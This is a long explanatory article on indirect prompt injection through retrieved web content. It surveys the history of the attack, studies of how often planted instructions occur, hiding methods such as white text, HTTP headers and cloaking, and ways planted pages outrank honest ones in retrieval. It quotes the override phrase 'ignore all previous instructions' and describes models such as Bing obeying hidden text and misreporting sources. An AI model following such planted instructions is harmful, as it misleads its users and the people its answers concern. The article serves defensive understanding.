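# Indirect prompt injection through retrieved web content, and who is responsible for the result

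## What indirect prompt injection is and who takes part in the chain

Indirect prompt injection is a technique for steering an AI assistant through the material it reads. Someone puts an instruction in a web page, forum comment or other document, and an assistant later reads it while working for somebody else. If the technique works, the assistant follows that instruction instead of doing what its user or operator asked. Security specialists worry most about assistants that can send email or spend money, because an attacker who hijacks one can take private data or act in its owner's name. An assistant that only answers questions can do less damage of that kind, but it can still pass on a false statement that the person who asked may believe, repeat or publish.

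### How a web page ends up beside the user's question

AI assistants run on language models, which are programs that continue text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), a language model computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The model's context is all the text available to it when it writes an answer.

Several parties usually contribute to that context. The company that runs the assistant supplies the operator's instructions, which set the rules and tone, and the user supplies a request. For many questions, the system also performs retrieval, searching for outside documents and adding their text to the model's input. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) lists the parts of a typical context: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the tools the model may use, and the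 output of each tool, which the software appends as more text. Text from web pages, emails and product reviews all ends up in the same stream of tokens as the instructions.

The text a model receives from a web page can differ a good deal from what a person sees. The programs that prepare web pages for a model typically keep the text and ignore the styling, so white letters on a white background come through like any others. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Adrian Saxton (2026) built a fake council page about bin collections with an annual fee of £52 and planted six instructions to AI assistants in it. Four of them reached the model as ordinary page text. The model received the £52 fee that a human visitor would see and, a few lines below it, a request to tell Saxton that the subscription was free.

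Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection, named after a language for querying databases. The attacker types a fragment of database code into a web form, and careless software runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, so that the database never executes the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no such separation, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The model therefore receives an order from the operator and an order in a stranger's web page as the same kind of input.

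Developers label outside text and train models to give it less authority, so Rijo goes too far in writing that a model has no mechanism for rejecting an instruction because it came from the wrong source. Models ignore most of the injected instructions now on the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports that compliance peaked at 8% across 13 models. But the labels are themselves tokens in the sequence, and trained models still sometimes follow instructions in outside text. These defences therefore lack the guarantee a parameterised query gives a database, that input will be treated only as data.

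### Direct and indirect injection

The first public examples were direct injections, in which the attacker typed the text into the system. According to Rijo, the security company Preamble had privately reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022 and called it command injection. That September, the data scientist Riley Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 model to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an order to ignore the request and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. On 12 September, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He hoped at the time for an equivalent of the parameterised query for language models, but in an update the following April he judged this extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs.

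In direct injection the attacker and the user are the same person, which limits the harm. Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, points out that a silly answer isn't a serious problem if the application shows it only to the person who typed the trick. An injection can do more harm when other people see the output. Within days of prompt injection being named, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any mention of remote work, and strangers soon got it to threaten publicly to overthrow the president.

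In the indirect form, the attacker takes no part in the conversation. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues argued in *Not what you've signed up for*, first posted in February 2023, that once a system retrieves outside documents, an attacker can influence other people's assistants without direct access to them, by placing instructions in material the assistants are likely to fetch. The user is a bystander who may have asked only for a summary.

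General definitions of prompt injection often don't distinguish it from jailbreaking. Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What is Prompt Injection?* covers any malicious input that makes a model misbehave, including attempts to get around its safety rules. Many writers call those attempts jailbreaks when users make them against their own assistants. Jailbreaks raise separate questions, since the person who receives the bad output asked for it.

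Two professors soon demonstrated indirect prompt injection on the open web. In March 2023, Mark Riedl added a line of white text to an academic profile page, asking Microsoft's Bing chatbot to mention that he was an expert on time travel, and Bing began to describe him that way. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton hid a request for the word "cow" in an online biography. MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023) reports that an AI-generated biography of Narayanan then said he had received many awards, "but unfortunately none for his work with cows". A July 2024 copy of his biography at Princeton University still contained the hidden note, by then addressed to chatbots in general.

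To avoid harming anyone, Greshake and colleagues put no instructions on public pages. They tested their own mock applications and also Bing Chat, which they ran in a browser sidebar beside files stored on their own computer. Their experiments showed that a model would follow hidden instructions once it received them, but not whether a search would retrieve them. Riedl's prank page showed that a search could, at least for a question about a named person whose own page is an obvious place to look.

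Greshake and colleagues used hidden text to instruct Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. It did so, and misreported its own search results in the process. They expected the same method to serve propaganda, undisclosed advertising and defamation. They argued that a search assistant with millions of users might spread false material, which skeptics of the threat from AI disinformation consider the hard part because writing it is already easy. They reported that their instructions often worked at the first attempt, but they had no figures for how often the attack worked or whether anyone would believe the output, and left both questions to later research.

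### Three sources of a false answer

An assistant may give a false answer because of an injected instruction, a planted claim, or an error by the model. A planted claim is a false statement placed where a model will read it, with no instruction attached.

In December 2024, the Guardian newspaper tested the effects of hidden instructions and hidden fake reviews separately on ChatGPT's search feature, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Manipulated With Hidden Instructions*. The journalists built a fake review site with a control page, which ChatGPT assessed normally. When they hid an instruction on the page to give a favourable review, the assessments became entirely positive, even where the page also carried negative reviews. When they hid glowing fake reviews without any instruction, the assessment was again positive.

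A planted claim does not have to be hidden. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter Thomas Germain describes writing a false article for his personal website about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists, including results from a contest in South Dakota. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then described Germain as a skilled hot-dog eater. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that the work took about twenty minutes and was easy because hardly anyone searches for the subject, so a single page can dominate it. Planting a false claim would be harder on an established topic, where many other pages contradict it.

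The third source doesn't require anyone to plant anything. Greshake and colleagues recall two cases from early 2023. ChatGPT falsely included a law professor in a list of scholars accused of sexual harassment, and it falsely stated that an Australian mayor had been in prison. Researchers call such inventions hallucinations. Assistants with a search function also make other mistakes, such as summarising a sound source wrongly.

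Whether a wrong answer comes from an injected instruction, a planted claim or a hallucination matters for both prevention and blame. Software that scans retrieved pages for instructions has some chance of catching an injected one, but a planted claim reads like any other sentence on the web. A hallucination has no outside author to pursue. The three can look identical to the user. Willison complained in 2023 that Bing and Google's Bard did not show the source text they had pasted into their prompts, which made it hard to tell which parts of an answer came from the search and which from the model.

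Strictly speaking, an answer is altered only if it differs from what the model would have written without the injected instruction, so proving alteration requires a comparison. The Guardian used a control page for this. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat, with no injected instruction, correctly summarised an article that it had misrepresented under attack. They could not say whether the instruction alone had caused the wrong summary, because the chatbot's earlier false replies were still in its context and may have influenced the later ones.

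The categories can also overlap on a single page. Khodayari and colleagues found one site with about 540 pages that instruct AI systems to ignore their previous instructions, treat the page as the authority on its topic and trust no other source. A model that complies may still give a correct answer if the page is accurate, but one that leaves out competing sources. The same instruction can make a model more likely to repeat a planted claim when the page is wrong.

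### The parties, and an invented example

In an invented case, a visitor to a home-improvement forum posts a comment in a thread about household water filters. The comment contains text that browsers do not display, which tells AI assistants to say that a particular filter has been recalled. There has been no recall. Some weeks later, a writer at a consumer-advice site asks an AI assistant whether the filter has any safety problems. The assistant searches the web and retrieves the thread, including the hidden text. The model follows the hidden instruction, and the assistant tells the writer that the manufacturer has recalled the filter. The writer does not check the claim, and the site publishes an article reporting the recall. When other people ask other assistants about the filter, those assistants find the article and cite it.

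| Party | Part in the chain | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction author | Writes the injected instruction | The visitor who posted the comment |
| Host platform | Runs the site on which someone else's instruction sits | The forum |
| Model developer | Trains the model | The company behind the assistant's model |
| Deployer | Runs the assistant under its own name and writes the operator's instructions | The company whose assistant the writer used |
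| User | Asks the question and receives the answer | The writer |
| Publisher | Puts the altered answer before others | The consumer-advice site |
| Those affected | Rely on the statement, or are its subject | Owners of the filter; its manufacturer |

Real cases seldom have a different party in every row. When Bing repeated Riedl's joke, Microsoft was the deployer and OpenAI, which supplied the model, was the developer. Google is both for Gemini. The startup behind the remote-work bot was both deployer and publisher, because its software posted whatever the model wrote. Some laws also use "deployer" for an organisation that merely uses an AI system in its work, which could include the consumer site.

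The instruction author is often the site's own operator rather than an intruder. Khodayari and colleagues traced most of the instructions in their main sample to site operators, some of whom wanted to keep AI systems from using their content. When the operator writes the instruction, there is no separate host platform. Visitors' comments, the route in the water-filter story, were the rarest origin they recorded.

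The writer in the water-filter story could have received the same sentence from either of the other two sources of a false answer. If the visitor had simply written that the filter had been recalled, without addressing an AI system, the comment would have been a planted claim. Without any comment, the assistant might still have confused the filter with another product that really was recalled.

The last step differs in kind from the earlier ones because the published article contains no instruction, hidden or otherwise, so a filter for injected instructions would find nothing to remove. The assistants that cite the article accurately report what a consumer site has published. It affects them as a planted claim would, although the writer believed every word. Assistants have already repeated one another's mistakes without an attacker. Greshake and colleagues mention a case from early 2023 in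 which search chatbots cited each other as sources for misinformation.

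## How instructions are planted in web pages and comments

A browser shows its user only part of what a website sends. Each reply from the site's server starts with HTTP headers, which are short labelled lines giving technical details such as the file type. The page follows, usually in HTML, which uses tags to describe the layout of the text. Anyone who controls part of the reply can put an instruction to an AI system in it, including in many places that readers never see.

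### Places for an instruction

The simplest method is to put the instructions in visible text. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a site impersonating a well-known betting brand. Its footer recommended the site as the only trusted source. Visitors can also add visible text in reviews, forum posts and article comments. People on X, formerly Twitter, have been baiting suspected bots with the phrase "ignore all previous instructions" since as early as September 2022, according to Know Your Meme's *Ignore All Previous Instructions*.

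An HTML comment is a note in the page's code that a programmer writes and browsers don't display. It is unrelated to the comments visitors post. Metadata gives the page's title and a short description, which other services use for link previews. Structured data restates facts from the page, such as a product's price, in a fixed format for search engines.

Khodayari and colleagues found instructions in all of these places. They found 15,387 in a search of 1.2 billion web addresses, with some additions from other sources.

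| Place | Ordinary use | Instructions found |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | Technical details that precede the page | 7,887 |
| Page elements | The text and layout that a browser displays | 4,608 |
| Structured data | Facts in a fixed format for search engines | 1,996 |
| Comments in the code | Programmers' notes | 675 |
| Metadata | The page's title and description | 221 |

Headers come first because site operators can invent their own. A header named X-AI held 6,535 of the instructions, and one named X-LLM held 1,022, from 1,017 different hosts (roughly, separate sites). It looks more like people copied the X-LLM configuration from one another than came up with it independently.

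Instructions can also be planted in llms.txt, a file that gives language models a short guide to a site. Jeremy Howard proposed it in September 2024. Only a few of the 584,107 files covered by Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* contained injections, though llms.txt seems an obvious place for them. Southern (2026), in *Some Sites Use llms.txt Like robots.txt, Common Crawl Finds*, puts the number at four, all written to make a point.

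Where someone can plant an instruction depends on their access to the site. A site's operator can put one anywhere, including in the headers and metadata. A visitor who leaves a comment normally controls only the comment's words and whatever formatting the site allows.

### Hiding text from readers

Browsers don't display headers, code comments, structured data or metadata on the page, so an instruction placed there doesn't need to be disguised. About 70% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in these places. The rest were in page elements, where an author has to use styling to hide text.

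The methods for hiding instructions in web pages are old. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) traces white text on a white background to search-engine spam from 25 years ago. Page authors also shrink text to a pixel, make it transparent, cover it with another element, place it outside the window, or use a style rule that stops the browser from displaying it. Many combine several of these methods. Unit 42 found one scam advertisement with 24 separate injection attempts, apparently so that some might get through if a security tool caught others.

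In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues loaded the pages in an automated browser and checked whether each of the 4,608 instructions in page elements was visible. They classed 2,703 as hidden and 236 as visible. Another 1,583 were no longer on the page, and 86 were on pages that would not load. When they also counted the instructions in places that browsers never display, they concluded that 87% of the whole collection was invisible to readers.

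In Unit 42's data, by contrast, 37.8% of the injections were visible plain text. Unit 42 doesn't list headers among its delivery methods, but that can't explain the whole gap. Without the headers, about three quarters of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' collection are still hidden, and only 3% are known to be visible. Definitions may explain some of the difference. Khodayari and colleagues count text as hidden when its contrast with the background is below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that web accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text, so some pale grey but legible text probably counts. They also count text outside the visible window, which might include a footer that a reader would have to scroll to. The samples also differ, since Unit 42 used its company's security data rather than a general archive of the web.

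An instruction that people can't see may not reach a model either. When Saxton tested six placements on the fake council page, instructions in two of them did not reach the model: an HTML comment and an image's alternative text, which describes the image for people who cannot see it. Software that keeps only a page's text also discards the headers in the server's reply. Many of the instructions in the collection could therefore affect only systems that pass the page's code or the server's full reply to the model.

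### How common they are

Khodayari and colleagues took their main sample from the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts for phrases typical of prompt injection and then checked the matches by hand. They also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue machines connected to the internet. The full collection covers 11,722 pages on 2,042 hosts.

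Checking by hand matters because the same phrases also appear in writing about prompt injection. When Google searched Common Crawl for a report it published in April 2026, most initial matches came from harmless material such as research papers, educational posts and security articles. Google used its Gemini model to sort the matches by intent before people reviewed them.

Of the pages with confirmed instructions, 9,676 came from Common Crawl, a rate of about 8 per million across 1.2 billion pages. The rate was lower among the 10,000 most popular domains and rose sharply beyond the top 100,000, although job listings, shopping and web hosting had higher rates even among some better-known sites.

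The true rate is higher, but nobody knows by how much, because a search for known phrases misses instructions in unfamiliar wording, in most other languages, in encoded form or inside images. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the instructions tried to override the model's existing task, but they had searched for wording of that sort. Their search could easily miss a polite request to mention one brand first, and they did not set out to count planted claims.

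A site can also show AI systems a different page from the one that people and ordinary crawlers receive, a practice called cloaking. In October 2025, the security company SPLX demonstrated this with a one-line check of the visitor's declared identity. It fed invented content to AI crawlers, which repeated it as fact (webhosting.today, *The file nobody watches*, 2026). Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, found 139 sites whose headers already recorded whether the server had classed the visitor as an AI bot.

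The largest gap is social media. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or refuse crawlers, which excludes most of LinkedIn, Facebook and X. Google acknowledges that people have seen prompt injections on social media, but it left those for a separate study. The figure of 8 per million therefore covers mostly static pages, including blogs and forums that a crawler can read, and is very limited evidence about comments on the platforms where people write most of them.

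### Who writes them and why

In the Common Crawl sample, site operators wrote 80.6% of the instructions. Contributors who post their own material on someone else's platform, such as job advertisers, wrote 17.6%. Visitors' comments accounted for 1.8%. In the full collection, comments accounted for 1.4%, or a little over 200 instructions. So instructions are planted in comments on the open web, as in the water-filter story, but there is little evidence of it.

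Many people who plant these instructions want to keep machines away or detect them. Khodayari and colleagues labelled 4,093 instructions as protecting content, for example by forbidding AI companies to train on a page or reuse personal details. Another 3,096 were meant to expose bots. In one job advertisement, the employer tests whether a person wrote the application by telling AI assistants to begin it with "I AM A BOT" and asking human readers to disregard the rule.

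Disruption is the largest category, with 8,894 instructions. Nearly all of these tell the model to produce garbage, such as the word "cabbage" five million times. Another 2,632 tell it to ignore its instructions, with no clear purpose. Only 13 are meant to extract secrets. One instruction can have several labels, so the category counts add up to more than the total of 15,387 instructions.

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but judging by their own counts, much of it seems to be a form of protest or self-defence. Of the 2,042 hosts in the collection, 1,864 carried a disruptive instruction and 1,795 carried one that protected content, so at least 1,617 carried both. One of their examples tells the model to return random numbers, then declares that anyone who trains AI on the site gives up their own intellectual property. Someone who puts that on a personal site is trying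 to control the use of their own work, so "attacker" is the wrong word for them, although a bystander who asks an assistant to summarise the page could still get nonsense.

The 1,521 instructions aimed at reputation matter most to people who read an assistant's answers. They make up about a tenth of the collection and come from just 139 hosts. About 1,040 promote content or a product, 502 demand a positive review, and 48 recommend job candidates. Another 542 tell the model to cite a particular source, and almost all of these come from the self-declared authority with about 540 pages.

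Most of these authors are praising themselves. The study has no category for false statements about somebody else, such as an invented product recall, although one job candidate used their page to tell hiring software to mark down every rival. The missing category is weak evidence that such statements are rare, because an author spreading a lie can write it as a planted claim, which a search for override phrases would miss.

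The wording is highly repetitive. After removing small variations, Khodayari and colleagues counted 363 templates, of which 54 accounted for 95% of the instructions. The most common appeared 3,504 times on 2,722 pages. The researchers found no evidence that the people who wrote the instructions worked together. Wording can also repeat because people copy jokes and protest notices, or because an operator adds a line to a site's layout and it appears on every page. Sixteen hosts carried more than 100 instructions each.

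Many of the instructions had been in place for a long time. The researchers looked up older copies of the October 2025 pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93% already contained an injection, as did 77% at six months and 66% at twelve. These figures don't measure how long a typical instruction lasts, because the sample excludes any that were removed before October 2025. The browser test suggests that instructions in the page text itself turn over faster, since about a third of them were missing by January. Some of the missing ones had been in job listings that had closed, though a few sites may have shown the automated browser a different page.

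### Reports from Google and the security companies

Google found a similar mixture in its scan. Some instructions were pranks, such as an order to change the assistant's tone. Others were meant to add helpful context to summaries, promote a business or turn AI systems away. One site tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. Attempts to steal data or destroy files were few and crude, and Google judged most to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

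Google also repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no totals, so the rise could be from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600, and the comparison uses only two points three months apart. Still, it is the best public evidence on the direction of change, and it covers a later period than the snapshot Khodayari and colleagues used.

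In a more alarming account from March 2026, Unit 42 says that attackers are actively weaponising the technique. In its data, attempts to make a model produce irrelevant output were the most common, at 28.6%, followed by attempts to destroy data, at 14.2%. Khodayari and colleagues found only 157 instructions containing destructive commands of that kind, about 1% of their collection. The difference may arise because a security company's data tends to contain more dangerous sites than a general archive. Unit 42's clearest criminal case was the advertisement with 24 injection attempts. It promoted a fraudulent offer of glasses, and the injections were meant to make AI software that reviews advertisements approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had succeeded against a working review system.

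Forcepoint, another security company, published ten live examples in April 2026 in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Sewani describes all ten as attacks, but several look like site owners protecting, promoting or amusing themselves on their own pages. One hidden notice, which Sewani classes as denial of service, cites copyright in forbidding AI systems to answer questions about the site and suggests a poem about corn instead. A blogger's hidden footer asks AI systems to credit the blogger by name and include the word "cows". The example Sewani considers the most technically sophisticated is labeled "AI funnies" in the page's code. Another asks for a secret key but also tells the model not to reveal "the flag", the usual term for the prize in a hacking contest, so it may belong to a puzzle.

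Other planted instructions are harder to excuse, such as one page's step-by-step directions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 lists the same site, so the two reports count some of the same cases. Sewani takes the shared wording across sites as a sign of organised tools. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the Google and Forcepoint reports, notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Copying is the simpler explanation for the shared wording, since Khodayari and colleagues found few templates among thousands of pages.

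Andrews, who works for the security company Signals Corps, looked only at headers. In 217 million replies from Common Crawl's September 2026 snapshot, 7,959 sites sent a header written for AI systems. Most of these headers pointed to another file, usually llms.txt. Only 30 sites attempted an injection, and 22 of those were pranks. Khodayari and colleagues had found header instructions on about 1,640 hosts, far more than Andrews found, even after accounting for Andrews sampling a tenth of one snapshot. But they also searched Censys and Shodan, and the two studies may distinguish injections from notices differently.

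The strongest evidence of organised fraud comes from Zscaler, whose researchers documented two campaigns in July 2026. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attackers pushed their sites up the search rankings so that AI agents would find them, then hid instructions off-screen and in structured data. One site posed as software documentation and contained instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained instructions for agents to treat the fake site as authoritative and rank it first. An agent that complied could tell its user that the fake site was genuine.

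By August, criminals had begun to develop their own tools for targeting AI agents, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). Google based its finding of low sophistication on pages crawled by February, before either of these reports.

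## How a planted page gets into the model's input

An instruction planted on a web page can change a model's answer only if a system retrieves the page for someone's question and the instruction is still there after software has prepared the page for the model. Many laboratory tests skip both steps and put the instruction straight into the context, so they measure what a model does with an instruction but not how often one would reach it.

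### From a question to a short list of pages

*Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examined ten AI search products and found that they work in broadly similar ways. The system first decides whether the question needs a search. If it does, a model in at least eight of the ten products rewrites the question as one or more search queries. The system sends the queries to a search engine or its own database, ranks the results and keeps the best. Software then extracts the text of those results and adds it to the model's context, and the model writes its answer. The rewriting makes it harder to plant a page, because the attacker has to guess queries that no user typed.

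A keyword ranking scores each document by how often it contains the query's words. The best-known formula, BM25, gives extra weight to rare words and adjusts for document length. A page about a "withdrawn purifier" would score zero for the query "water filter recall", even if it was what the user wanted.

An embedding ranking can find that page because it compares meanings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A specialised model computes one for each document in advance and one for each query as it comes in. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

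$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Here *q* is the embedding of the query and *d* that of the document. The top of the fraction is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The bottom is the length of *q* times the length of *d*, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means a closer match. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but for the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

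The system keeps the *k* highest-scoring documents, often five or ten. Many systems then apply a reranker, a slower model that compares the query with these documents more carefully. If the language model receives only five documents, a planted page ranked sixth has no effect on its output.

Some systems rank passages instead of whole pages. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) describes a test system that cuts pages into overlapping passages of 256 to 768 tokens. An instruction at the bottom of a long page could end up in a passage with little other text, and the rest of the page would then not raise that passage's rank.

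### Whether a search would find planted text

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted document must meet. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents.) The retrieval condition is that the document ranks among the top *k* results for the target question. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer when given the document.

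The two conditions can conflict. A document that merely repeated the question would rank very high but wouldn't supply an answer. Zou and colleagues wrote each document in two parts, one to match the question and one to make the model give the false answer. They added five such documents per question to a collection of about 2.7 million texts, and the model gave the false answer to 97% of the questions. The documents contained false claims but no instructions to the model, and the five for each question might have been most of what the model read.

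An injected instruction is less likely to meet the retrieval condition, since an order to ignore all other sources has little in common with a question about bank accounts. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary questions would retrieve such text. They used 11 public collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents each, on subjects including medicine and finance. For each collection, they took 100 queries and planted one document per query, containing an instruction to answer "Yes" whatever the question. On its own, the instruction never reached the top five results in any collection.

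Planted pages can still reach models despite that result. Chang and colleagues tested an instruction on its own, but on the web an instruction usually sits on a page about some topic, and the page's other text can bring it up in a search. Riedl's request about time travel needed no special wording to be retrieved because it was on Riedl's own academic page.

The researchers then put a short string of words and word fragments in front of the instruction to make the planted document more similar to the query. A program found the string by trial and error, using ordinary paid access to the embedding model, for as little as $0.21 per query. In seven of the collections, five to ten tokens were enough to bring the planted document into the top five almost every time. On the harder collections, about 15 tokens typically did so for more than 80% of queries. Larger and newer embedding models were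 no less vulnerable.

An attacker outside the laboratory would know less about the query and the embedding model. Chang and colleagues tuned each string to a particular query, but rewording the query usually lowered the attack's success rate by less than ten percentage points. The choice of embedding model mattered more. Strings tuned on a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model, while strings tuned on OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested.

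Chang and colleagues also tested how the attack affected the final answer. In a simple question-answering system with 11 open models, all fairly small, a single planted document often made the model say "Yes" to nearly every question. An email assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o was much harder to steer. The planted email was always among the five retrieved, but the assistant gave the attacker's answer in only 2% to 16% of trials, depending on the added text. The study's headline figure of over 80% is for a different harm, in which several cooperating agents sent secret login keys to an attacker, and does not measure how often an answer changes.

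Their retrieval system used embeddings alone, with no keyword search or reranker. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, tested a fuller system on Amazon product listings. It retrieved ten listings, used a reranker to cut them to five, and had a model recommend three. The researchers applied seven published attacks to listings that would normally have come tenth after reranking, and about a fifth of the altered listings were no longer retrieved.

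The outcome depended heavily on the wording. A stock instruction to override the model's task got its product recommended about 44% of the time when the researchers guaranteed that the listing would be retrieved, but only about 15% when the listing had to compete for a place, because the extra text made it a weaker match for the shopper's query. The most successful attack, at about 54%, used another language model to write promotional text that repeated the query several times. Three attacks that used machine-tuned strings of tokens succeeded less than 2% of the time, but they were designed to sway the final model rather than the search, so the test doesn't show whether a reranker would stop the strings that Chang and colleagues used. Yin and colleagues chose a model that they knew was easy to manipulate, so their percentages are probably too high for the best current assistants.

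### Rare topics and search-engine manipulation

A planted document has to outscore the honest ones, so its chances depend on how closely they match the query. Chang and colleagues measured this competition by the similarity score of the fifth-best honest document. In a medical collection where that score averaged about 0.64, their attack never failed. In the largest collection, the average was about 0.75 for the queries where the attack worked and as high as 0.82 where it failed. The number of documents in a collection made no visible difference, so even an enormous collection offers little protection if hardly any of its documents deal with the question.

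This helps explain why Germain's hot-dog article worked so quickly. It is also relevant to the water-filter story. People seldom publish pages to say that something has not happened, so before the comment appeared there was probably no page stating that nobody had recalled the filter. The hidden instruction would have competed with general reviews and product listings, few of which mention recalls.

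An attacker can also invent the topic. In one of the two campaigns that Zscaler found, the attackers made up a software library and built a site full of keywords about installing it and fixing its errors. Zscaler shows the site at the top of the search results. No genuine page could compete, because the library didn't exist. The attackers behind the fake DeBank site had to compete with the real one, so they filled their site's title and metadata with phrases such as "DeBank Login".

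Attackers can make a planted page rank higher with old methods of search-engine manipulation, also called SEO (search engine optimisation) poisoning. These methods help an injected instruction reach the model because many AI products get their candidate pages from ordinary search engines. They can be very effective in a small collection. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a filter for this stage, reports a test without the filter on a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts. Planted documents with the query's main words packed into the title reached the top ten for all 300 queries under BM25, a keyword-based ranking method.

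Commercial AI search is harder to fool with ordinary spam. Chen and colleagues took 1,000 manipulative sites that had reached Google's top 50 results and ran the same queries through nine AI search products. The products excluded 99.78% of the sites from their final references, mostly at the retrieval stage. But many of the queries were for illegal goods or services, and ChatGPT declined to search for about three quarters of the full set. A product that reads only a handful of results would also miss most of Google's top 50 even if it made no attempt to block spam. The result is therefore weak evidence that these products would exclude a planted page that looks relevant to an innocent question.

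Chen and colleagues had more success with sites designed for AI search. They put up 450 such sites and found two techniques that doubled the rate of manipulation over a baseline: filling a page with the rewritten queries that a system was likely to generate, and dividing the text into segments.

The line between manipulation and good practice is unclear. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a shop that claims to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones". A model is likely to recommend the shop to someone who asks for the best and cheapest smartphone, even if the claim is false. Matching a page to what people search for is also standard advice for honest site owners, so the wording alone can't show that a page is meant to manipulate a model.

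### Pasted links

When a user pastes a link and asks for a summary, the system doesn't have to rank pages, so a planted instruction can reach the model even if its page would never rank high in search results. The page may also be the only source in the context. Mascellino reports that when Zscaler tested the fake DeBank site on 26 models, two mistook it for the real one without the genuine site to compare, but none did when they had both. The attacker still has to get the link to the user, which limits the reach of this route unless many people are already sharing the page.

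An assistant may not read a page even when the user pastes a link to it. OtterlyAI, a company that sells software for monitoring AI search, put white text on a white background on a test site and included the site's address in six of its seven questions. Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude read the hidden text. Gemini and ChatGPT found it only in their slower research or reasoning modes, and Perplexity couldn't fetch the page. In a second test, ChatGPT described a different blog with a similar name. By then, OtterlyAI had added a hidden instruction to treat the site as a trusted source, and no assistant obeyed it. Because the test used only one nearly empty site, it mainly shows that these products differ in how reliably they fetch pages.

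### What survives the extraction of text

Once a system has the page, the extraction software determines which words the model receives. When Saxton tested the fake council page on 15 September 2026, the software kept only what the page's HTML stores as ordinary text, so it dropped the instructions in the HTML comment and the image's alternative text. It let through the other four, which were in a block hidden by the page's styling, in white text on a white background, in a one-pixel element and in a visible note to AI assistants.

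Other software works differently. In Guo and Wei's system, alternative text must have reached the models, because they followed instructions in it for about 28% of queries. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) compares ten extractors for office documents and finds that most both include hidden content and omit visible content. Some pass on hidden slides and speaker notes, while others leave out visible footnotes and text boxes. Someone planting an instruction usually can't know which extractor an assistant uses, so they have a good reason to put the same instruction in several places. The format in which a model receives a page may also affect whether it complies, and Khodayari and colleagues tested four common formats.

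Saxton asked about the bins in three ways: from a phone, through a run set up like a scheduled job, and through a research agent that could write files, create tasks and send email. Each time, the model gave the correct prices and collection days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text, and obeyed none of them, including the one to say the subscription was free. Saxton then looked for new files, tasks, emails or agents and found none. The test covered one page on one person's home system, and Saxton doesn't rely on the models to refuse next time, because the next page will use different wording.

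## Why models follow text they were asked to read, and how often

Saxton's assistant received four planted instructions and followed none of them. Other models have followed similar ones, and nothing in the design of a language model rules this out. How often it happens depends mostly on the model's training and the instruction's wording.

### How training makes a model obey

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. It first learns to continue text from an enormous number of documents. At this point it might continue a question with more questions, as an exam paper would, so developers then train it on requests paired with good responses and reward it for carrying requests out. This makes the model more likely to carry out anything that sounds like a request. The effect can occur wherever the wording appears in the context, including the middle of a retrieved page.

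Developers label outside text and train models to rank instructions by source. This makes models less likely to follow instructions in that text but does not prevent it. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google DeepMind has acknowledged that models "sometimes struggle to differentiate between genuine user instructions and manipulative commands" in retrieved data.

AI agents that use tools have the same weakness. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and traces every attack on agents' use of tools to a single cause, "principal trust inversion", which roughly means that an outsider's text gets the authority that belongs to the user or operator.

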